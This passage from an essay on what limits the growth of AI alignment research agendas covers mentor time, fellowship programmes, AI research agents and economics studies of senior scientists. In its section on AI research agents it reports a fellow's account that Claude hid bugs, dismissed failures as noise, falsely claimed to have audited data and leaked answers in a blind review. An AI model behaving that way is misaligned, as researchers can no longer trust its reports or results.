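Something similar may have happened at Dovetail. A later group of fellows had too many talks to fit into one day. One fellow, Santiago Cifuentes, presented extensions of a published result that capable agents must contain a model of their world. The extensions cover agents that behave partly at random and worlds that agents can only partly observe. Once someone has proved a first theorem, others can each try to remove one of its assumptions.

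Senior researchers can also make a problem easier to divide. Altair noted that a professor who already runs a laboratory can more easily spin off small projects and papers. An agenda that seems indivisible may just lack someone who knows how to divide it. In that case, more mentors would help if they could find new projects as well as supervise existing ones.

The economist Trammell (2026) gives a more general version of this argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one, so extra researchers help only if they can do different useful work and then combine it. In Trammell's model, effective research effort is the number of researchers available or the number that current methods can use at once, whichever is smaller. Better tools raise the second number. For example,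 a factory with an accurate simulator could test several improvements at once instead of trying them one after another on the production line.

Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually held back technology more than a lack of ways to divide their work. This counts somewhat against the view that the structure of the problem limits most agendas, but his claim is about technology in general, and alignment theory could be an exception.

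### How structure acts through mentoring

Even when a research problem is hard to divide, it may limit growth by taking up mentors' time. A mentor with eight hours a week for juniors can take four if each needs two hours, but only two if the ideas take twice as long to explain. Those juniors may also need longer before they can mentor anyone else. In the earlier growth model for an agenda that trains its own mentors, these effects lower *c*, the number of juniors each mentor trains in a year, and raise *T*, the time to independence.

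Suppose that a hard-to-divide agenda has *c* = 2 and *T* = 6, compared with 4 and 3 in the base case. It still keeps 10% of its trainees as mentors and loses 10% of its mentors a year. The yearly growth factor *g* then satisfies

*g* = 0.9 + 0.2 / *g*^6,

which gives *g* ≈ 1.05. The number of mentors grows by about 5% a year and takes about 14 years to double. In that time the base-case agenda would grow about eightfold.

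| Case | *c* | *T* | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 4 | 3 years | 16% | 4.7 years |
| Twice as long to independence | 4 | 6 years | 11% | 6.5 years |
| Half as many juniors per mentor | 2 | 3 years | 6.5% | 10.9 years |
| Both | 2 | 6 years | 5% | 14.3 years |

Most of the slowdown comes from training fewer juniors. The agenda also becomes more vulnerable to losing trainees, because it must retain 5% of them to avoid shrinking, up from 2.5%. It would have to retain 31% to grow as fast as the base case. That might be possible if people who master a difficult theory are unusually committed to it, but nobody has published the figures.

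The slow agenda is in most danger at the start, because its first trainees don't become mentors until year seven. If it begins with two mentors, the expected number falls to 1.1 by year six and takes about 13 years to get back to two. If the two founding mentors leave independently, there is a 22% chance that both have gone by year six, compared with 7% over the base-case agenda's three-year wait for new mentors.

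Both views can be right. A shortage of mentors may be what limits each agenda's growth, while differences in problem structure explain why some agendas get more mentors than others. Problem structure can also affect how much funding and how many applicants an agenda attracts. According to the essay *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, the most important technical problems tend to be hard for other people to understand, which makes them less likely to attract funding, mentorship or collaborators.

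### Where the two views disagree

The views conflict if the structure of a problem limits progress no matter how many mentors an agenda has. Let *S* be the number of people who can do useful, separate work on the problem at the same time. The earlier formula for intake leaves out *S* because an agenda can admit people even when it has nothing useful for them to do. In the earlier example, an agenda with two mentors took eight people, and a third mentor raised the intake to ten. If *S* is five, three of the first eight duplicate other people's work or wait for results they need, and the two juniors added by the third mentor have nothing useful to do either. If *S* is 30, all ten can contribute.

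One test would be to add a capable mentor to a hard-to-divide agenda and see how its size and results change. If mentors are the constraint, both should grow, but if structure alone is, the agenda should gain people and make little extra progress. The new mentor would have to work on the agenda's existing question, which many Connectors would not want to do, and the test would have to run long enough for the juniors to learn the background. The number of papers would be a poor measure of progress. Altair thought a skilled writer could have turned the Dovetail fellows' work into papers, but that most of those papers would have wasted readers' time.

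ARC is now running something close to this test. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano announced that he was returning as executive director to lead its search for mechanistic explanations of neural networks. Jacob Hilton stayed on as vice president of research, and Christiano expected rapid growth within months. But ARC is also hiring someone to automate as much of its technical work as possible, so faster progress might come from AI rather than from another senior researcher.

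Slow progress would also be ambiguous, because ARC could divide the work well among many capable people and still fail if good explanations of neural networks are too hard to find. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks the approach may prove wrong within 6 to 12 months.

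## Whether one mentor's time can be stretched

Training a senior researcher takes years, but a programme can hire an assistant for an existing one within weeks. If assistants, group teaching or better tools let every mentor supervise twice as many juniors as well as before, a shortage of mentors would hold an agenda back only until somebody paid for these measures. Fellowships have tried several of them, and some have published results.

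### Research managers

MATS used to offer its fellows optional meetings with support staff about planning, productivity and careers. The staff did not usually meet the mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor could see different staff members, which made it hard to notice problems the fellows shared. In autumn 2023 MATS tried a different arrangement with Ethan Perez, a mentor from Anthropic. One staff member met each of Perez's fellows every week, asked about the research itself, and wrote Perez a report on everyone's progress and difficulties, so that he could know before a meeting who was stuck and why.

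The pilot went better than MATS had expected, and in winter 2023–24 nearly all fellows met a research manager at least once. Afterwards MATS asked mentors how many productive hours they had gained from the manager over the ten weeks. The median answer was 4 hours and the mean was 8.9. At the usual two hours of contact a week, one fellow takes 20 hours of a mentor's time, so the median gain would cover a fifth of the time needed for another fellow and the mean gain just under half. About 15 mentors reported a total of 130 hours gained, enough for six or seven more fellows.

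In the earlier growth model, a mentor takes two fellows in each of two rounds a year. Adding the mean gain to each round would raise the growth in mentors from 16% to 19% a year, while the median gain would raise it to 17%. These figures are generous because they count fractions of a fellow, and a mentor who saves 24 minutes a week has only a fifth of the time needed to take on another.

Managers also probably did not save mentors much work. When MATS asked mentors whether they would otherwise have spent the time to do the manager's work themselves, 57% said probably not, 36% said probably, and 7% said almost certainly. So for most mentors, the manager mainly gave fellows help they would not have had.

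Fellows reported a larger gain, averaging 21 hours each and totaling 1,200 hours. That equals the work of three extra people over ten 40-hour weeks, with no extra mentors. On these figures, research managers add more by making existing fellows more productive than by making room for new ones.

All these numbers are self-reported, and they are inconsistent with each other. Fellows also estimated that the manager had helped them accomplish 14% more, which would be 56 hours of a 400-hour programme instead of 21. MATS considered the two questions functionally similar. Comparing similar fellows with and without a manager would provide much better evidence.

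A manager can do some things that a mentor can't. For example, fellows may tell a manager about a problem they would hide from the mentor whose recommendation they need. But 40% of the mentors who had a manager suggested that managers could use more research experience. If managers have to be researchers, programmes will recruit them from the same people who might become mentors.

For summer 2026, MATS also reviewed applications centrally for the first time, which should save mentors time before a round starts.

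### Teaching many people before choosing a few

Neel Nanda teaches a large group, using little of his time per person, and then supervises a small one closely. In winter 2023–24 he accepted 30 people for training and kept ten. His later call for applicants, *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (2025), explains why he thinks a small amount of a supervisor's time can help a lot. A mentor who has slowly acquired research taste can apply it quickly. The mentor might need five minutes to see that an experiment can't distinguish between two explanations, and the mentee can then spend a week running a better one.

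Applicants first spend about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice. Around 32 of them then do the training phase and its research sprint, so Nanda has seen their work twice before he chooses about eight to supervise. These fellows continue in pairs, and each pair meets him for an hour and a half a week. With eight fellows, this takes six hours a week, whereas separate meetings of the same length would take twelve.

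People who don't reach the last phase still benefit. In summer 2025, five of them found other mentors at MATS through the training, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. In winter 2023–24, 39 people took part in the training, including some who knew they couldn't progress. But Nanda warns applicants that he is only one person working with more than 30 participants, so they have to direct their own learning, which suits some people much better than others.

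The number of people he supervises closely has not grown. He had ten fellows in winter 2023–24 and eight in summer 2025, and he planned for about eight in each of the next two rounds. Over that period, MATS expanded its research management and AI tools improved greatly. MATS may have set the number of fellows he takes, and he also runs a team at Google DeepMind. Even so, he has worked unusually hard to stretch his time, and he has used the time he saved to teach more people briefly and choose among them more carefully.

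Nanda also writes down much of what he would otherwise have to repeat. He offers applicants a long list of research problems and a file of papers, tutorials and code, which they can load into an AI model and ask questions about. Preparing such a guide takes him the same time whether ten people use it or a thousand. It can replace much of the explanation and many requests for reading suggestions, but it is less likely to replace the advice he considers his main contribution, such as when to abandon a project or what else could explain a result. That advice depends on the details of each project.

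### Newer mentors and shared streams

Programmes can also expand by using less experienced mentors. SPAR allows late-stage doctoral students to be mentors, but accepts undergraduates only in exceptional circumstances. It handles the administration and requires mentees to write regular progress reports.

SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025, more than 80 that autumn, and more than 130 in spring 2026. SPAR says it did not lower its standard for mentors between the last two rounds. Some of the growth came from a broader scope, including 11 projects in biosecurity, but the spring 2026 round had about 58 projects in alignment, evaluations and control, more than the entire programme had a year earlier. Evidently, many people at this level could supervise a project and had not yet done so at SPAR.

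The quality of the supervision is less clear. In a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd wrote that SPAR's latest round had accepted about 300 people, roughly three times as many as MATS. Kidd would bet that the SPAR participants' average research impact was significantly lower, but acknowledged that the programmes might differ in many other ways. One difference is how many hours participants work. If SPAR's mentees averaged ten hours a week, 300 of them would do 3,000 hours of research a week, compared with 3,920 for the 98 full-time MATS fellows of summer 2025, so the average mentee would achieve less than the average fellow even with an equally good mentor.

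The main advantage of newer mentors is that an agenda's recent trainees can start supervising almost immediately. They also get practice at managing people, which they will need if they become senior. But mentors who have to stay close to their existing research, as SPAR's most junior ones do, can only add variations to an agenda that someone else has set. Eventually they will need that person to tell them which variations matter.

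Sharing a stream saves time only if the mentors divide the work, either by each taking some of the meetings or by one answering questions while the other is busy. If both attend every meeting, they spend twice as many hours as one mentor would. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* is a fellow's account of working with two mentors who had full-time jobs at different companies. The mentors were still usually unavailable between weekly meetings, so the retrospective advises replying at once if a mentor sends a message. Other fellows filled some of the gap. In casual conversations with them, the fellow learned that other people were already pursuing two of the fellow's ideas, and so avoided two dead ends.

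MATS is expanding in another way, by moving to three rounds a year, according to the *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announcement. This takes more of a mentor's time rather than letting them supervise more fellows per hour. If a mentor takes two fellows in every round and three-quarters of them stay for a six-month extension, the mentor has an average of 2.4 fellows at any one time with two 12-week rounds a year, and 3.6 with three.

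### What larger groups cost

Universities have far more data on what happens when one person supervises many others. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, emailed 2,849 leaders of biology research groups in the United Kingdom and asked how many people worked for them. They got 398 usable replies and counted the papers each of those leaders had published in the previous five years. The average group had 7.3 members, including the leader, and the average leader had published 22 papers.

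Larger groups published more, but not in proportion to their size. On a logarithmic scale, the slope between group size and papers was 0.57, so a group twice as large published about 2^0.57 = 1.48 times as many papers. This looks like evidence of overstretched leaders. But when Cook and colleagues fitted the original numbers, they found that a straight line did as well as a curve. If *x* is the number of people besides the leader, then

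papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9*x*.

Each additional person was associated with about 1.9 more papers, regardless of group size. Output per person fell in larger groups because the leader's contribution, equal to that of about five other members, was averaged over more people. At these rates, a leader with eight staff and students would publish about 25 papers, compared with a combined 35 for two leaders with four each.

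For alignment, this suggests that a fifth or eighth junior can be as productive as the second, but that another leader adds much more than another junior. Cook and colleagues recommend funding more leaders unless other staff cost less than a fifth as much, although they expect this to lower the average quality of leaders. We can't tell from the data what would happen if a given mentor took on more people, because the best leaders may have the largest groups, as at MATS. A junior who publishes many papers may also still not be learning to choose research questions.

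Other studies disagree about group size. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviewed 51 papers, of which 12 reached a single conclusion about the size of research teams. Three found that returns rose with size, three that they fell, and three that they stayed constant. Two found that medium-sized teams did best, and one was unclear. The evidence for economies of scale was stronger for whole universities and institutes, which can share equipment and support staff.

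Studies of output also leave out what happens to the juniors, which matters more if an agenda is short of future mentors. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups*, examined this in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. They measured group size by counting everyone the same mentor trained within five years of a mentee's graduation. For each graduation year, they compared mentees in the largest quarter of groups with those in the smallest quarter. In their main analysis, a mentee "survived" if they mentored at least one person within 25 years, which is close to what retention means for an alignment agenda.

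Physics World's *Early career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave*, which covers an earlier version of the study, gives 1990 survival rates in physics of 61% for small groups and 33% for large ones. Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers* reports that, in the published version, the survival rate from the 1980s to 1995 was 38% to 48% lower in large groups.

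A large group can still produce more future mentors in total. At the physics rates, four mentees in a small group would produce 2.4 mentors, while twelve in a large one would produce four. A large group needs 1.85 times as many mentees to match a small one (61 / 33), so doubling a group would produce only about 8% more mentors if size caused the whole difference in survival. The large-group survivors in the study also tended to train more people themselves, which would help an agenda a generation later.

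Group size may not be the whole cause, but a large group still predicted a lower chance of survival after Xing and colleagues matched mentees on factors such as the mentor's publications and the mentee's early record. They think mentors with many mentees have too little time for each. As evidence, they report that survivors from large groups had written more papers with their mentor than dropouts had, while small groups showed no noticeable difference. But mentors may write more papers with the people who already look most likely to succeed. The data also leave out help from postdoctoral researchers and other colleagues, which is the kind that research managers and co-mentors provide in a fellowship.

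### Whether MATS fellows got worse as the rounds grew

The sharpest public dispute about growth in alignment training took place in late 2025, in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd had written that MATS's standards had risen with every round for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was astonished and replied that the median fellow had obviously kept getting worse over the last few rounds. He said half of the fellows finishing the programme couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human existence. They might be better machine-learning researchers than earlier fellows, he said, but they would contribute less to the field.

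Kidd replied that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage), and that mentors' ratings, programming scores and job placements had all improved. Kidd rejected the claim about half the fellows, but agreed that the share of Connectors, who develop new research directions, seemed to have fallen. The number of Connectors had probably grown with the programme.

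Habryka was not persuaded by the acceptance rate, because as a programme becomes more prestigious, more people learn to look like what it selects for, so it can reject a larger share of applicants and still admit worse ones. Habryka also suspected that ratings had risen because more of the mentors now wanted only machine-learning skill. Kidd thought this was basically correct and a good thing. In Kidd's view, Habryka was looking for different skills from those most of MATS's highly rated mentors wanted. Kidd added that even the technical mentors Habryka rated highly mostly seemed to care about research ability and to think fellows could learn strategy and research taste on the job.

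The two largely agreed about how the fellows had changed but disagreed about what makes a good fellow. One person who attended in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 thought quality had slipped a little. They remembered more impressive people in the earlier round, but also more very incompetent ones, and said most fellows in 2025 were very concerned about existential risk. Another reader pointed out that the first rounds drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years, and that later rounds had to recruit newcomers once those people had taken part.

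Overstretched mentors probably don't explain any decline, because the number of fellows per MATS mentor fell from about three in winter 2023–24 to 1.7 in summer 2025. If the fellows did get worse in Habryka's sense, the more likely reason is that the programme added mentors who were looking for something else. A commenter on *Simon Lermen's Shortform* similarly argued that individual mentors mostly set the requirements for fellows, while MATS influences those requirements indirectly by choosing the mentors. Adding mentors can therefore change what an agenda's trainees know, even if each trainee gets plenty of attention.

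Ratings broken down by individual mentor, which Habryka asked about, would show whether the same person was rating fellows more highly over time. MATS has also asked mentors to rate fellows' commitment to reducing AI risk. In winter 2023–24, mentors gave 85% of fellows at least 6 out of 10, where 5 meant that a fellow might switch focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient. Answers to the same question from later rounds would test Habryka's view more directly than programming scores, though mentors who don't care much about strategy may be poor judges of it.

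### AI research agents

AI agents can now write code and run experiments with little supervision, so they could change the value of a mentor's time more than any of these methods. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that under standard economic assumptions this increase meant coding agents alone had more than doubled what an individual Anthropic researcher could get done.

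AI agents might take over the work of juniors. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, ranks alignment research tasks by how easily AI can do them. Running a clearly specified experiment is easiest because it is quick to check. It is followed by open-ended technical work, then turning a vague worry into a precise question, then judging which directions are worth pursuing. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to do nearly all of the specified work within 6 to 12 months, but only to double the speed of turning worries into precise questions over the next 18 months. Africa therefore recommended that the field stop funding people to run experiments and invest in researchers with good taste.

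If that is right, a senior researcher using agents could pursue an agenda that once needed several Iterators. The agenda's output would depend less on how many juniors the mentor can supervise and more on the mentor's own judgement.

The people Teichman interviewed for MATS in late 2025 also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. They said that AI tools helped experienced engineers far more than beginners. Beginners often accept badly designed AI code that an experienced engineer would notice and correct, and others then have to rewrite what they build. This impression from interviews may already be out of date. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents basically didn't work before December 2025 and basically had worked since. Better agents might need less correction, which would help beginners most.

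*MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* describes how much correction AI agents needed in early 2026. The fellow used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for all coding, and settled on running two experiments at a time with it. When the fellow tried four, all of them had critical logical flaws, because the fellow couldn't keep that many in mind and check Claude's work properly. Claude hid bugs, dismissed failures as noise, and claimed to have audited data it had barely looked at. When asked for a blind review of a dataset, it often gave away the answer by putting the name of the behaviour in the file name. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* warns that such details will date quickly, but at that point a new researcher could supervise about as many agents as a typical mentor could supervise fellows.

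Faster experiments can also use up a mentor's time. The same fellow learned to run 32 processors for half an hour instead of two for eight hours, which used the same number of processor-hours but gave results 16 times sooner. The fellow still met the mentors only once a week, for just under an hour. A fellow who brings twice as many results to that meeting gets half as much advice on each, unless they first work out which results deserve attention.

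Agents could either free up mentors' time or overload them. Suppose, for example, that a mentor has eight hours a week for fellows and splits each fellow's share between reviewing experiments and everything else.

| Situation | Experiments the mentor reviews per fellow | Minutes on each | Other minutes per fellow | Hours per fellow | Fellows in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 4 | 15 | 60 | 2 | 4 |
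| Twice as many experiments | 8 | 15 | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| Twice as many, but the fellow screens out half | 4 | 15 | 60 | 2 | 4 |
| The fellow screens, and AI answers routine questions | 4 | 15 | 30 | 1.5 | 5 |

Agents could either halve the number of fellows per mentor or raise it by one, depending largely on whether the fellows can screen their own results. Experienced people are better at this, so agents may lead mentors to choose fellows who already need little help.

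Using AI agents in place of juniors could leave beginners fewer ways to become senior. *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), an essay about AI and doctoral training, imagines a new professor who gives each student a project that the professor could finish in a month or two. The student needs a year, which the professor accepts because the project is mainly meant to train the student. If an agent finished the project in a day, the professor would have the result, but the student would miss the training. A mentor who took on juniors mainly to get research done would then have little reason to keep taking them on.

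*Junior engineers tragedy of the commons* makes a similar argument about software companies. Each company can save money by keeping its senior engineers to oversee agents and not hiring juniors, but if they all do this, nobody trains the next generation of seniors. It argues that programmers learn mostly by solving problems alongside more experienced colleagues, which would be hard to replace with written instructions. A training fellowship has more reason than a company to keep taking beginners, but its fellows still need jobs afterwards.

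In the growth model, if agents led each mentor to train two juniors a year instead of four, the number of mentors would grow by 6.5% a year instead of 16%. If agents also let those juniors try many more research questions and see how they turned out, the juniors might learn faster, but even cutting the time to independence from three years to one would raise growth only to about 8%. The model doesn't measure discoveries, however, and an agenda with good agents could make much faster progress while adding hardly any people. A slow supply of new mentors might then do little harm.

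Coding agents may also open alignment research to people it used to exclude. According to the notes to Kidd's interview on The Cognitive Revolution, these agents have begun to lower the engineering barrier. Someone with good research ideas but weak programming could now test them without waiting for an engineer. Kidd has also suggested that mentors may start to value knowledge of AI safety strategy again as AI takes over more of the Iterators' work, which would move MATS partway back towards the kind of fellow Habryka preferred.

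All of this assumes that research taste stays harder to automate than experiments. Africa believed, with some doubt, that it would for at least 18 months. What feels like taste might be ordinary reasoning over many options, which AI could learn to search quite suddenly. A junior researcher could then ask an AI at any hour whether a question was worth pursuing, and the number of senior researchers would no longer limit how many people could get good advice.

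## What happens to a research area when senior people arrive or leave

When an agenda with a famous leader grows quickly, the leader may have caused the growth or may have picked an agenda that was about to grow anyway. Researchers can't use surveys to distinguish these explanations, because good mentors, good students and promising problems tend to be found in the same places. Economists studying other sciences have avoided this problem by studying senior people who arrived or left for reasons unrelated to how their research was going, such as a purge, a sudden death or the collapse of a state.

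### What beginners and colleagues lose

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law expelling Jews and political opponents from the German civil service, which employed most university professors. By the end of 1934, 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors had lost their posts. They were younger than the colleagues who stayed and had produced 47% of the profession's recent work in leading journals, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin five of its 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

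Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used these uneven losses to measure how much professors affect doctoral students' results. The data cover 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics from German universities between 1923 and 1938. Waldinger compared the change in results after 1933 in departments that lost professors with the change elsewhere. This removes any lasting advantage that Göttingen had over smaller places, as well as the effect of national policies that applied to every department. In some departments the dismissed professors were less cited than their colleagues, so the average quality of the staff rose while their number fell, which helped Waldinger separate the effect of professors' quality from the effect of their number.

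The quality of professors had a large effect. When the average citations of a department's professors rose by one standard deviation, a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal rose by 13 percentage points, and the chance of ever becoming a full professor rose by 10 points. Overall, 24% of students published in a top journal and 19% became full professors. According to Times Higher Education, Waldinger ruled out the possibility that students suffered merely because they had fewer professors.

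Becoming a full professor in mathematics roughly corresponds to retention in an alignment agenda. If better mentors raised an agenda's retention by the same proportion, from 10% to about 15%, annual growth in the growth model's base case would rise from 16% to 23%. Cutting the time to independence from three years to one would raise growth by the same amount.

Waldinger measured the quality of whole departments, so part of the effect may come from seminars, classmates or a famous professor's recommendation rather than from being taught research taste. Some students also lost a supervisor halfway through a thesis, which may do more harm than never having had that supervisor.

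In *The role of mentorship in protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) used records of who supervised whom in mathematics to study how many students a mentor's own students went on to train. Among the students of prolific mentors, those trained early in the mentor's career went on to train more students than expected, and those trained late went on to train fewer. Students of mentors who trained few people also trained more than expected, which fits the studies of group size. These are only correlations, since no outside event decided who studied with whom, but they are mildly encouraging for alignment, where many mentors are near the start of their careers.

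Established researchers depended much less than students on the people around them. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) applied the same method to the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts. According to an abstract of the paper, the quality of a professor's department had no effect on the professor's own productivity, but the quality of the professor's co-authors had a strong effect. Students had no such network of co-authors outside their university, so they needed good researchers nearby.

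Departments that lost professors still declined for years. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) attributes this to weaker hires afterwards rather than to lower output from those who stayed. An alignment team that loses its best researcher might likewise keep up its work for a time but find it harder to attract good recruits.

Sudden deaths provide better evidence of how losing a senior scientist affects co-authors. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. They compared 5,267 of these scientists' co-authors with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who were still alive. The bereaved co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

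Unfinished joint projects can't explain much of this loss, because the average co-author had last published with the dead scientist more than nine years earlier. The loss was steeper for co-authors who worked on topics similar to the dead scientist's, and when the dead scientist had been more heavily cited. It was no steeper when the dead scientist had influence over grants. Azoulay and colleagues therefore think the co-authors mainly lost a source of ideas, but caution that they could test only some of the ways a star might have helped people get resources.

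The co-authors in this study all held faculty posts, so it doesn't measure what happens to beginners. The loss became statistically clear only three or four years after the death. The main lesson for alignment may be that an agenda that loses a senior researcher could look healthy for several years because others are still working on that person's last ideas.

### Newcomers who follow a senior person

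The same purge also shows what happens where senior people arrive. Of 535 chemists who taught at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of them went on to work in the United States. Between 1920 and 1970, chemists from the group of 535 held American patents in 166 technology classes. Moser and colleagues compared the 60 classes in which the émigrés had patents with the 106 in which only other German chemists did. They excluded the émigrés' own patents to measure only the effect on American inventors.

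After the émigrés arrived, patenting by Americans rose by 31% in the émigrés' classes relative to the others. The émigrés might have moved into American fields that were about to boom, so Moser and colleagues also made a comparison based on the classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to plan for life in America. That comparison gave an increase of 71%. The higher figure fits historical accounts in which antisemitism kept émigrés out of some of the most promising American fields.

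The increase came from newcomers to the émigrés' fields. Each émigré class attracted about 58 extra inventors a year, three-quarters of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. American inventors who had already patented before 1933 did not contribute to it, and those who worked mostly in the émigrés' fields became, if anything, slightly less likely to patent. The mentor view predicts this pattern, because on that view senior people help a field grow mainly by bringing others into it.

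It is less clear that the émigrés trained these newcomers. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had eight patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, mostly in the émigrés' fields. Another 154 people, who shared patents with those 47, went from 131 patents to 1,529. Together, the two groups had at most 2,100 patents after 1933. The 31% increase represents an extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes, which would come to about 170,000 by 1970. Even if many patents count in several classes, the émigrés' known collaborators can account for only a few per cent of the gain.

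The rest might have come from students who never shared a patent with their professor, from lectures and publications, or from companies that hired more chemists once a field looked promising. The émigrés may also be getting credit for other people's influence, since at least 34 younger German chemists moved to the United States at about the same time and patented in the same fields. When Moser and colleagues allowed for each class's earlier trend, many of the yearly estimates were no longer statistically significant. So the finding that newcomers drove the growth is more convincing than the 31% figure, and neither measures mentoring directly.

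Mathematics had a similar influx sixty years later, with a much worse result for the mathematicians already there. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, explain that Soviet and American mathematicians had worked in near isolation from each other for decades and specialised in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics.

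Borjas and Doran attribute much of the difference between Soviet and American specialties in mathematics to where particular senior people happened to work. Andrey Kolmogorov founded a school at Moscow State University that for four decades attracted some of the best young Soviet mathematicians, including Vladimir Arnold, who started a new field. The United States had no such pair and did far less work in the areas they developed than its size would suggest. In the 1950s, John Milnor at Princeton and Raoul Bott at Harvard built up the topology of manifolds, and the Soviet Union never developed anything comparable. These histories fit the claim that senior researchers determine which agendas grow, but they are not experiments, and money and politics also mattered. Soviet mathematicians had less funding for work that needed equipment, which held back computer science, and according to one American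 who knew some of them, statistics was politically dangerous.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, about 30% of them to the United States, according to a 2012 summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet work to those whose research did not. The first group became less productive and less likely to write an outstanding paper. Its weaker members became more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing.

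The émigrés seem to have been good mentors, since their students were more productive over their careers than other students from the same universities. But students whose American advisers worked on topics similar to those of Soviet mathematicians lost more productivity than the émigrés' students gained. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the Americans' lost output, and there is no evidence that American mathematics as a whole grew much.

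The likely reason is that universities had limited posts and journals had limited pages. In the formula for an agenda's intake, this is the case where the number of jobs sets the limit, so a new mentor's trainees take posts that would have gone to another mentor's trainees. Chemists faced no similar limit on patents, because the patent office does not ration them by field. A new senior researcher, however good a teacher, therefore enlarges an area only if it has room for the people who follow.

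### Newcomers whom a senior person keeps out

A senior researcher can also hold a field back by discouraging people with other ideas. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this using a larger sample of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, about half of them after a long illness. They used the topics of each scientist's recent papers to define 3,076 narrow subfields, and compared these with more than 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

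After a scientist's death, papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The additional papers came mostly from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. These papers addressed the subfield's main questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere and seldom built on the dead scientist's work. They were also especially likely to become highly cited.

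Few of the 452 scientists who died could have blocked outsiders directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three sat on the panels that judge federal grant applications, and another three edited journals. Most of the new entry occurred where the dead scientist had been especially accomplished, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders hadn't wanted to challenge a dominant figure. The scientist's circle may also have kept discouraging outsiders after the death. Fewer outsiders seemed to enter where the former co-authors had more influence over funding and journals, or where people in the subfield mostly worked with each other, though some of these differences could have been due to chance.

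The subfields as a whole grew by about 5%, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from no change. They did not shrink because the dead scientists' co-authors had produced only about 11% of the papers. If *s* is the share of an area's work that comes from its leader's co-authors, and the two groups respond as they did in the life sciences, then the percentage change in the area's output after the leader's death is

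8.6(1 − *s*) − 20.7*s* = 8.6 − 29.3*s*.

| Share of work by the leader's co-authors | Lost from co-authors | Gained from others | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (life sciences) | −2.3% | +7.7% | +5.4% |
| 29% | −6.0% | +6.1% | About 0 |
| 50% | −10.4% | +4.3% | −6.1% |
| 80% | −16.6% | +1.7% | −14.8% |

An area therefore shrinks after losing its leader if the leader's co-authors do more than about 29% of its work. Many alignment agendas have only one or two leaders, so the co-authors' share must be well above that. Losing a leader's ideas and supervision would probably hurt these agendas more than any opening for outsiders would help them. The calculation is rough, because outsiders might respond quite differently to an agenda that depended so heavily on one group of collaborators. But it shows how a senior person can keep rivals out and still be essential to the area's growth.

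More entry into one area can also mean less work in others. The outsiders who moved into a dead life scientist's subfield did not publish more in total, because they wrote fewer papers on other topics. The deaths therefore seem mainly to have changed what existing researchers worked on. In the American chemistry data, by contrast, most newcomers had not previously patented in any of the classes, so the arrival of senior people may have enlarged the field as a whole.

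### How far this applies to alignment

Most fellows have few professional contacts when they start, so they resemble the German doctoral students more than the German professors and should depend heavily on the quality of the people around them. But a fellowship lasts three to six months, while the students spent about three years on a dissertation, so a good mentor has much less time to influence a fellow unless the two keep working together in an extension or a job.

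Times Higher Education reported that Waldinger advised policymakers to run large doctoral programmes at a few excellent universities. The equivalent in alignment would be to assign most fellows to the few best mentors. That might train each cohort better, but the evidence from the life-science deaths suggests it could also leave the field with fewer rival approaches. Waldinger's results also can't show how well the best mentors would do with many more people.

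Alignment has few tenured posts, but it also has jobs outside universities, so it may not resemble mathematics in the 1990s. If AI companies are quickly hiring people to work on an agenda, another senior researcher can increase the total number of people working on it, as seems to have happened in chemistry. If an agenda offers only a few jobs at small non-profits, a new mentor's fellows will mostly compete for them with the existing mentor's fellows. Competition for attention could remain a problem in both cases, because although online publication removes the limit on journal pages, funders and other researchers can read only so much.

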